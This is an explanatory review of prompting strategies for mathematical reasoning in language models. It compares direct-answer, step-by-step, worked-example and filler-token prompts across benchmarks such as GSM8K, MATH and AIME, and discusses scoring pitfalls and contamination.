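# Prompting strategies for mathematical reasoning in language models: how direct, step-by-step, backward, verification and conceptual prompts compare

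## The five strategies and how they are scored

A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it starts from is called the prompt. A prompting strategy is an instruction, or a set of worked examples, that changes how the model works on a problem without changing the model itself. The effect can be large in mathematics. A model that gets a question wrong when it has to answer at once may get it right when it can write out the arithmetic. Since 2022, researchers have also tried many other instructions, such as telling the model to reason back from the goal, check its finished work or state the governing principle before calculating.

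### What a model does with a prompt

The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it. At the top of the stack the model produces one token. It then appends that token to the text and runs the stack again on the slightly longer input, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain in their survey of what this architecture can compute. If F(w) is the token that the model produces from a text w, and the dot means "joined to the end", the text grows by the rule

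w₀ = w, wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ · F(wᵢ₋₁)

until the model stops.

A language model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but operations that depend on earlier results must happen in successive layers, so the number of layers limits how many the model can do in a single pass. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit, because each result becomes part of the input and the next pass can start from it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare each written token to a recurrent state, a memory that the model carries forward.

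Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the argument exact in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a model with fixed depth and numerical precision that must answer immediately can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. This class excludes even deciding whether most of the input bits are ones. If the model can write T intermediate tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. But if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model is still limited to AC⁰.

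Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four synthetic tasks. Modular addition is easy to parallelize, and a single layer solved the simplest version without written steps. The other three tasks (composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a logic circuit) seem to need serial work. On these, models that answered immediately needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out steps needed only a modest number of layers.

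These theorems concern what some setting of the model's weights could compute, not what training finds, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to real trained models a central open challenge. School problems also tend to need only a short chain of operations, perhaps short enough to fit inside a large model's layers. The theory does support the point, made informally by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) when they introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that written steps let a model use more computation on the problems that need more steps.

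### Five prompts for one problem

Each strategy adds a different instruction to a simple problem such as this one: "A tank contains 240 litres of water. Someone drains a third of it and then adds 35 litres. How much water is in the tank?" The correct answer is 195 litres.

| Strategy | Instruction that goes with the problem |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Reply with the number only. Write nothing before it." |
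| Step-by-step | "Work through the problem step by step, then give the answer." |
| Backward reasoning | "Start from the quantity you have to find. Ask what you need to know to get it, and keep going back until you reach the given numbers." |
| Self-review | "Here is your solution. Look for an error in each step and rewrite the solution if you find one." |
| Conceptual | "Before you calculate, state the principle that links the water in a tank to what flows out and in. Then apply it." |

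With the direct prompt, the model has to do all the arithmetic inside its layers. With the step-by-step prompt, also called chain-of-thought prompting, it writes something like "240 ÷ 3 = 80, 240 − 80 = 160, 160 + 35 = 195". The prompt is zero-shot if it contains no worked examples (the best-known version is "Let's think step by step") and few-shot if several solved problems come before the new one. Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompts.

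Backward reasoning starts from the goal and uses the same arithmetic. The final amount is what remained after the draining plus 35, and what remained is 240 minus a third of 240. This has no advantage on the tank problem, but it might help on a problem with far fewer possible steps back from the goal than forward from the given facts.

A backward check starts from a candidate answer, hides one of the numbers in the question, and has the model recover it. Suppose a tank holds 240 litres, someone drains a third and adds 35 litres, and the model must find how much the tank now holds. The correct answer is 195. The backward check gives the model 195 as the final amount, replaces 35 with x, and has it solve for x. The model gets 35, which matches the original question, so the answer passes. If the model had thought that a third of the water stayed in the tank, it would have answered 80 + 35 =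 115. Solving correctly for x would then give 115 − 160 = −45 and expose the mistake. But if the model misread the draining the same way again, it would compute 115 − 80 = 35 and the wrong answer would pass.

In self-review, the model reads its own solution, criticises it and revises it if it finds a fault. It has no hidden number to compare against, so the method depends on whether the model can recognise an error it has just made.

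The useful reply to a conceptual prompt is an equation stating that water at the end equals water at the start, minus outflow, plus inflow. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes two conceptual methods. In step-back prompting the model first answers a general question about the relevant concepts, and in analogical prompting it first generates its own worked examples. The prompt can also supply the idea itself. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave models short hints drawn from similar solved problems and told them to use the hints in their solutions.

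Much of this is old advice to human solvers. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya recommended working backwards, looking back over a finished solution, and looking for a related problem already solved. Alan Schoenfeld, who studied how undergraduates used the book, found that they were often unsure which of Pólya's dozens of suggestions to use on a given problem. When a prompt names one strategy, the model doesn't have to make that choice, which may help or hurt.

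### Forced, free-form and step-by-step answers

Comparisons between strategies need a baseline, and three quite different ones have overlapping names. In a forced direct answer, the model is not allowed to write any reasoning. In a free-form answer, it receives only the problem and may or may not write steps. A step-by-step prompt makes the model write steps.

To force a direct answer, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, ended the instruction with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". For Anthropic's models, which let users write the start of the reply, Greenblatt also began it with "Answer:" so that the model had to give the answer next.

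Reasoning models need a stronger measure to make them answer immediately. Their developers have trained them, largely by rewarding correct solutions, to write long reasoning before they answer, even when nobody asks for it. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was an early example. The experiments in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) got an immediate answer from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, by inserting the marker that closes the model's thinking section, opening an answer field, and letting the model produce exactly one token, the letter of a multiple-choice option.

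The response to a free-form prompt depends on the model. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models from 2024 a question about mixing fruit drinks whose answer is 15 litres. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, wrote six numbered steps and answered correctly. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, began with "16 liters", reached 15 a few lines later, then continued and returned to the wrong answer. Pushkin and colleagues chose the question to show this contrast, and they note that Llama also sometimes writes good steps unprompted.

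Language models wrote out steps without being asked even before reasoning models existed. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) compared two prompts for ChatGPT, "Calculate:" and a longer one that asked for a step-by-step solution. The step-by-step prompt did not raise accuracy on any group of problems, and overall accuracy was 66% with it, against 74% with "Calculate:". When given only "Calculate:", ChatGPT answered easy problems directly but still wrote out steps for long expressions. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of writing steps on long expressions, where steps should matter most.

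Papers use the label "direct" for different kinds of prompts. Liang and colleagues call their baseline "Direct Answer Prompt", but its first line tells the model to solve the problem "step by step". They use "direct" to mean that the model gets no outside hints, which is reasonable for a baseline, but any gain they report over it is a gain over a step-by-step prompt. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) has three prompts whose names all begin with "Direct I/O". One is the bare question, one asks for a step-by-step solution, and one asks for only the final number.

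The term "zero-shot" is also ambiguous. Pushkin and colleagues use it for prompts that contain only the problem, whereas in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) the default zero-shot prompt includes the request to "reason step by step". Readers can often tell what was compared only by finding the exact prompts, which are usually in an appendix.

### What the scores measure

Most studies report final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's final answer matches the known one. This measure is easy to compute and looks objective, but the result can depend heavily on how a program finds the answer in the model's text. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, one worked example that ended in a special answer format. When they counted only answers in that format, accuracy was 3.0%. When they had the model restate just its final number, accuracy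 under the same prompt was 86.9%, so hardly any of the difference can be due to the model's mathematics.

Final-answer accuracy also ignores the reasoning behind an answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), reproduces a solution that correctly reasons that two girls planted ten flowers between them, and so five each, but ends with "Final Answer: 6". That solution scores zero. Pushkin and colleagues collected model solutions with correct final answers and found some whose reasoning did not justify the answer, yet these receive full marks.

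An advantage of short answers is that researchers can count them. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a researcher samples many solutions to the same problem and takes the most frequent final answer. The sampling needs some randomness, because a model that always picks its most probable next token will normally produce the same solution each time. If ten attempts at the tank problem end in 195 six times, 115 three times and 205 once, the vote returns 195. Ten attempts also take about ten times as much compute as one, which complicates any comparison with a strategy that ran only once.

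A simple majority vote doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have few lines in common. Researchers instead use a proof grade, which experts or a grading model assign by scoring the whole argument against a marking scheme. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, each problem is worth seven points. A grader can catch a gap in a proof even when its last line is correct. However, the grade depends on who gives it, a grading model may accept a confident but empty step, and reading proofs is slow, so studies tend to cover few problems. A proof that earns five points out of seven may contain a good deal of correct mathematics, but it still doesn't prove the theorem.

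Four kinds of test material recur in this literature:

- GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set, most of which take three or four simple steps, and about 7,500 more for training, from which researchers often draw worked examples.
- MATH has a test set of 5,000 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students with fifteen questions to a paper and a whole number as each answer. There are two papers a year, so on one year's thirty questions a single extra success is worth more than three percentage points.
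- Olympiad problems call for full written proofs, and the marks are for the argument.

All of this material is public once a contest or data set is released, and some of it ends up in the training text for new models. Greenblatt found signs of this for MATH and past AIME papers. Leaked questions distort comparisons between strategies as well as overall scores. A model that remembers an answer can give it without any steps, so direct prompting looks stronger than it is and the benefit of written reasoning looks smaller.

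## Step-by-step prompts on school word problems, 2022 and 2026

In 2022 even the largest language models did badly on grade-school word problems when they had to answer at once. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the GSM8K test set this way. When Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question, it solved 56.9%. In August 2026 Pushkin and colleagues published a re-test on the same benchmark with three much smaller models. Two of the three were less accurate with worked examples written by people than with the question alone.

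### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote the eight examples by hand. Each is a short word problem with a solution of a few sentences that ends with "The answer is" and a number. In one, a server room has nine computers and gets five more on each of four days. The solution multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20, adds the original 9 and ends with 29. Some examples need only one addition or subtraction, so they are easier than most of the test problems. The researchers did not tune the wording and used the same eight examples on four of their five sets of mathematics problems.

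The examples in the comparison prompt had answers but no working. A model that copies this pattern gives a number immediately, so the baseline uses examples rather than an instruction to get a direct answer. The models always chose their most probable next token.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
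| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Codex | unknown | 19.7% | 63.1% |

These are GSM8K scores from 2022. LaMDA is another Google model, GPT-3 and Codex are from OpenAI, and the GPT-3 sizes are the researchers' best guess. PaLM 540B and Codex both beat the previous GSM8K record of 55% with prompting alone. That record was set by a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions.

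The gain from step-by-step prompts depended heavily on model size. In all three families with several sizes, these prompts slightly lowered the accuracy of models under 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. To see what larger models did better, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. It had misunderstood the question in 20, left out one step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM, the largest, fixed a good share of each kind. For example, one problem asks how many 6-inch pieces come from a wire 4 feet long. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

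Wei and colleagues called this an emergent ability of scale, meaning that nobody could have predicted it from small models' results. They also noted that bigger models usually get more training, so size may not be the cause. Later models suggest that size wasn't the whole cause. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is about as big as the smallest PaLM and solves around four in five GSM8K problems when it writes steps.

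A correct final answer usually meant a sound solution. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA 137B had reached the right number, and found only one or two that did so by chance (two according to the main text, one according to an appendix). Of the 50 wrong solutions they also read, just under half needed only a small repair, such as correcting the arithmetic or adding a missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or were incoherent.

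### Which part of the worked solution helps

Worked solutions might improve scores because they contain an equation, make the reply longer, or put relevant ideas into the text. Wei and colleagues tested a separate prompt for each explanation on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. LaMDA scored 6.5% with answer-only prompts and 14.3% with prompts showing full steps.

LaMDA scored 5.4% when prompted to write only an equation before the answer, so the benefit of step-by-step prompting cannot come just from writing the equation. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, and the model must find the total. With only an equation, LaMDA wrote "4 + 20 * 0.25" and answered 6. With full steps, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in all. The hard part is turning the story into an equation, and the model seems to need sentences for that.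 On ASDiv, a set of easier problems, the equation-only prompt scored 45.9%, close to the 46.6% with full steps and well above the 40.1% baseline.

The next prompt had the model write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation that the problem needed. Accuracy was 6.4%. The dots gave the model extra passes through its layers but no way to write down an intermediate result, so this is some evidence that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The evidence is limited because an equation such as 5 × 4 + 9 has only a few characters, so the dots added much less computation than a written solution does, and the models had no training in using dots. Greenblatt found in 2025 that some newer models can make use of such filler.

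In the last variant, the model gave its answer before its reasoning and scored 6.1%. The examples still contained reasoning but didn't help, which suggests that worked solutions do more than call up relevant knowledge. The simplest explanation is that a model cannot use reasoning it writes after its answer.

The wording of the examples also mattered. When two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. A deliberately terse version, in the style of GSM8K's own solutions, gave 11.1%, and three sets of examples from GSM8K's training problems gave 12.6% to 12.7%. Every version beat the 6.5% baseline, but the best and worst were more than six points apart, nearly as much as the 7.8 points gained with the original examples.

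### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues did not test prompts without examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) did so within months in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, and found that one sentence could provide most of the benefit of the eight examples.

Their procedure calls the model twice. The first prompt gives the problem after "Q:", followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model then writes its reasoning. The second prompt contains all of this text, including the reasoning, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first number, so it records "probably 375 and 376" as 375. The second call is there because a model with no examples to copy may end its solution in any form.

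The baseline also forced a direct answer, because its single call went straight to the answer phrase and the model had to produce a number at once.

The main tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The step-by-step prompt raised its accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 simpler multi-step problems. PaLM 540B went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The prompt gave little or no gain on one-step problems, and small models did not benefit.

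Kojima and colleagues then tried 16 sentences, including the original, on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Nine encouraged reasoning, four were misleading and three were irrelevant.

| How the reply begins | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
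| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1% |
| No sentence, direct answer | 17.7% |

The single word "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", perhaps because text that starts this way normally goes on to a list of steps. Accuracy varied by 33 points across the nine encouraging sentences. Results with the misleading sentences show that the model followed the content of the instruction to some degree. Accuracy was 18.7% when the sentence asked it to think step by step but reach a wrong answer.

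The irrelevant sentences also come close to a free-form prompt. After "It's a beautiful day." the model could write anything before the second call asked for the answer, but it did no better than with a forced direct answer. So text-davinci-002 seems to have rarely worked through a problem unless something prompted it to, and in 2022 an instruction to write steps could help a lot.

### Instructions against worked examples

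With the same model on GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues could compare the two ways of getting steps:

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Two examples with steps | 41.3% |
| Eight examples with steps | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the sentence | 51.5% |

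Eight worked examples gained 38 points over a direct answer, and the sentence asking for steps gained 30 on its own. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing out steps, whichever prompt elicited them. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, later found across many models and tasks that steps improve on direct answers by a similar amount with or without examples.

Examples can also mislead a model about the kind of answer it should give. When Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense before the MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% for the step-by-step sentence without examples. The same examples did much less harm on a multiple-choice algebra test, probably because the answers had the same format.

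Small differences between these scores mean little. Wei and colleagues measured 46.9% for text-davinci-002 with their eight examples, and Kojima and colleagues measured 48.7% with the same model and examples.

By 2025, adding examples to the prompt had mostly stopped helping. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng and colleagues tested open-weight models on all of GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison measured only what the examples added. Recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series did no better with examples, or slightly worse. Examples still clearly helped Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B, both from 2023, and Llama 3.2 1B, a recent but very small model.

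Some of the earlier advantage of prompts with examples came from scoring. A common evaluation program took the last number in the reply as the answer, although the prompt asked for the answer in a box. Examples taught the models a format that the program could handle. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the prompt without examples scored higher. They also replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX", and in most cases accuracy barely changed, so the models can't have been learning much mathematics from them. Their explanation is that recent models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more make no difference.

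Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same GSM8K accuracy with eight examples as with none, but the examples changed the outcome on 183 problems. The model got 92 problems wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. It got another 91 wrong both times.

### The August 2026 re-test

Pushkin and colleagues compared the kinds of prompt directly on three models from 2024: Mistral's Mathstral-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with some emphasis on reasoning.

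Besides the free-form prompt, they tested a one-line instruction by making the model's reply begin with "Let's think step by step". For the human-written examples, they drew between one and sixteen random problems from GSM8K's training set, along with the dataset's solutions. They also had each model solve the training problems itself and used its correct solutions as examples. They averaged each result over ten runs with different random examples. Because the models always chose the most probable token, repeated runs of a prompt without examples should give nearly identical results, so the ten runs mainly average out the effect of which examples were drawn.

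For prompts with human-written examples, they extracted the final answers both with a fixed rule that looked for the data set's format (four hash signs followed by a number) and by having the model restate its number.

| Model | Free-form | One-line instruction | Best result with human-written examples | Best result with the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
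| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Each "best result" is the highest score across all numbers of examples and scoring methods, which slightly favors the prompts with examples. Even so, prompts with human-written examples scored lower than the one-line instruction on every model. On Mathstral, they scored almost ten points lower than the bare problem. Mistral's published score for Mathstral, 77.1%, came from a prompt with examples. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce it, but their free-form score is higher, so the usual way of testing may have underestimated the model.

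Llama gained 14 points from the one-line instruction. When its prompt contains only the problem, it sometimes gives a number first and then writes reasoning that leads back to that number, as it did with the fruit-drink question. Requiring the reply to begin with "Let's think step by step" prevents it from opening with an answer. Mathstral and Qwen, which write steps without being told to, gained only 2.3 points each.

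Other recent models also write steps by default. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of its text together instead of producing one token after another. On 250 GSM8K questions, when the prompt specified only the answer format, the model wrote out its reasoning in 96.4% of replies, with a median length of 277 tokens. Explicitly asking for steps changed little, raising the share to 100% and the median to 284 tokens.

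### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples guide a model towards writing steps, but they also make it imitate someone else's style, follow an unfamiliar answer format and deal with text about other problems, which may distract it from the question. A model that would not write steps by itself gains more from the guidance than it loses to the distraction, while a model that already writes good steps is only distracted. The results on answer format allow a partial test of this explanation, and the outcome differs for each model.

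Qwen's results are the clearest evidence that the format lowers accuracy. With one human-written example in the prompt, Qwen nearly always ignored the hash-sign format and scored 3.0% under the fixed rule. With sixteen examples, the rule failed to find a valid answer in just 4.6% of its replies, and the score rose to 81.1%. But when the model stated its answer separately, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.5%, so Qwen had become better at copying the examples and slightly worse at solving the problems. An explicit instruction to use the format lowered its accuracy by 1.8 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of examples, even when the format did not affect the scoring.

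The other two models don't show this loss. The same format instruction raised Mathstral's accuracy by about one point, and its effect on Llama was small, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Mathstral lost its ten points under both scoring methods, and with two or more examples the fixed rule failed to find a valid answer in at most 2% of its replies. So its solutions themselves were worse with human-written examples.

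The style of the human solutions in those examples seems to have hurt Mathstral, which fits the account that Pushkin and colleagues give. The presence of other problems in the prompt can't be the main cause, because Mathstral scored between 81.6% and 83.6% with its own free-form solutions as examples, close to the 83.8% it reached with no examples. A simpler explanation might be that the solutions in GSM8K are short, and a model that copies them may write fewer steps and lose some of the benefit of writing them out. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when terse examples in the GSM8K style helped LaMDA less than fuller ones. Comparing the lengths of Mathstral's solutions would help to separate the effect of distraction from that of brevity.

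The evidence against human-written examples is also weaker for Qwen than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. Their text gives Qwen's best score with such examples as 83.4%, five points below its free-form score. But their table lists 87.6% for four examples with the answer stated separately, only one point below the free-form score. The evidence that examples seriously harm a capable model therefore comes mostly from Mathstral's results.

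Pushkin and colleagues also predict that free-form answers will eventually beat any instruction that people write, much as learned features replaced hand-designed ones in earlier machine learning. That may well happen, but in their experiment the one-line instruction helped all three models. Mathstral and Qwen each gained 2.3 points, or about 30 of the 1,319 problems. If the instruction changes which problems a model gets wrong as much as the examples did for Llama in the study by Cheng and colleagues, chance alone would rarely produce a net change of 30. So the gain is probably real, though it doesn't exceed chance variation by a wide margin.

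The exact setup matters at least as much as the instruction to reason step by step. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 86% on GSM8K, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' error counts, when given the request "Please reason step by step" and no examples. Pushkin and colleagues measured 81.4% for the same model with "Let's think step by step". Differences in wording, scoring or software between two careful studies changed the score by nearly five points, about twice the effect of the instruction on Mathstral or Qwen.

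### Newer and larger models

The three models that Pushkin and colleagues tested have seven or eight billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and they are now two years old. There is less evidence about stronger models, and much of it is not about school mathematics.

The closest test is Khan's *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), which ran three OpenAI models on GSM8K. GPT-5 solved 94.00% of 1,317 problems when given only the question, and 96.36%, or 31 more problems, when also asked to think step by step and state its final answer clearly. On a sample of 100 problems, the same request raised GPT-4o from 88% to 93%. Khan was mainly interested in a stricter prompt, which banned common sense and allowed only the numbers in the problem. It raised GPT-4o to 97% on the sample but gave GPT-5 no gain over the plain question. Khan concluded that rules that prevent mistakes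 in a weaker model can make a stronger one read problems too literally.

There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Khan asked each question once. The paper's model label is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. One worked case also has the wrong answer key. It asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the answer is 17, but Khan gives 18 and counts a reply of 17 as an error.

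Part of GPT-5's gain may also come from how Khan's program read the answers. When a reply had no marked final answer, the program took the last number in it, so "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would count as 40. Only the step-by-step prompt asked for a clearly stated final answer, so some of those 31 extra problems could be ones where the program misread a correct answer to the plain question. Cheng and colleagues found the same kind of scoring problem with examples.

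For reasoning models, the most careful measurement used science questions, not mathematics. In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each one 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation, and another told it to think step by step.

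Among the reasoning models, the step-by-step request raised average accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Replies took 20% to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. Small effects are to be expected because a reasoning model probably reasons before its visible reply even when told to answer directly, so a request for steps mostly repeats what the model already does.

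Models without built-in reasoning gained more over a direct answer, up to 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0. Most of them wrote short steps even when Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction either way. Gemini Pro 1.5 improved on average with steps, but the share of questions it got right in all 25 repetitions fell by 17.2%, which a single run would not have shown. Written steps helped it on hard questions but led to occasional mistakes on easy ones. Strong models now get nearly everything right on GSM8K, so such mistakes could matter more there than gains on hard questions.

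The benefit doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger, though. *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of problem solving in quantum science, compares ten non-reasoning models with and without a step-by-step instruction. The gains were generally small, but some of the largest were in the better models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and the chat version of GPT-5. Many weaker models barely improved, perhaps because the questions were too hard for them with or without steps. Wei and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that written steps helped only once a model had reached a certain level of ability.

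Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the leading models of 2026. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests four leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on mathematics problems, but its two prompts ask for either a solution or several different solutions, so neither tests the effect of asking for steps. Researchers have little reason to run that test on GSM8K now, because GPT-5 left fewer than 80 problems unsolved with no instruction at all, which leaves little room for a prompt to show improvement. A fair test would need harder problems, repeated runs, and the same request for a clearly marked answer in both prompts.

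## Direct answers from frontier models

By late 2025, the strongest language models could answer almost half of a set of easy competition problems without writing any steps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured this in December 2025 for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. When it had to answer immediately, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, scored 45.2% if the prompt contained the problem once and 51.2% if it contained the problem five times. With a budget of 12,000 tokens for reasoning, it scored 90.6%.

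### Why the problems had to be new

The standard tests were no use for this experiment. With no reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right on MATH and on past papers of the AIME and the AMC (the easier American contests that lead to the AIME), and its success rate was unrelated to how hard the problems were. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination, because a model that works problems out, rather than remembering the answers, should get fewer of the hard ones right. Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty itself, and bad ratings could also hide a relationship. But the same kind of rating did track success on the problems that Greenblatt collected instead, so the ratings can't have been meaningless.

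Direct scores on MATH and AIME were so high that written reasoning could add at most 10 to 20 points, but it added 45 points on the new problems.

Of the 907 problems in the new set, about 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Greenblatt suspects that most of the problems appear somewhere in the training text, though usually not next to their answers, and that more than 2% of the answers in the set are wrong. Some of the 9.4% of problems that Opus 4.5 missed with reasoning may therefore have wrong answers in the key.

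One of the problems asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The answer has a short formula (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105), and Opus 4.5 got it right when the prompt contained five copies of the problem. The model got the wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. There are only eight, but finding them takes a small search, which is hard to do without writing out the steps.

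The second test consists of 3,000 random arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". The inner brackets give −805, then −27, then 1836, then −1901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each one needs the result before it, so a model that answers at once has to fit them into successive layers. Memory can't help much here, because a program generated the expressions at random.

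### Repeated problems and filler

Greenblatt put ten solved problems before each question as earlier turns in the conversation, each showing only its answer. He then added text between the question and the answer. One version repeated the problem, up to 40 times on the arithmetic. The other added the word "Filler:", a count from 1 to some number, and a sentence explaining that the count gave the model extra space to process the problem.

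The table gives scores for some of the 2023–2025 models. For the competition problems, the prompt contained either five copies of the problem or a count to 300, and for the arithmetic, either ten copies or a count to 100.

| Model | Competition, one copy | Five copies | Filler | Arithmetic, one copy | Ten copies | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
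| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
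| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

A six-point gain on 907 problems is about 54 more correct answers, and a gain as large as Opus 4.5's would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Most of the benefit comes from the first two extra copies of the problem. In a fuller run on the arithmetic, a second copy raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.2% to 55.1%, a third raised it to 58.5%, and further copies added only a point or two. Very long filler tends to lower scores again.

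Several models showed no reliable gain from repetition. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are old or small, but also Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which were only weeks or months old when Greenblatt ran the test. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems. Greenblatt interprets the results as a fairly sharp threshold of ability, above which repetition gives every model about the same boost. The threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed score, since Haiku 4.5 started at 24.5%, well above Claude 3 Opus, and didn't reliably improve.

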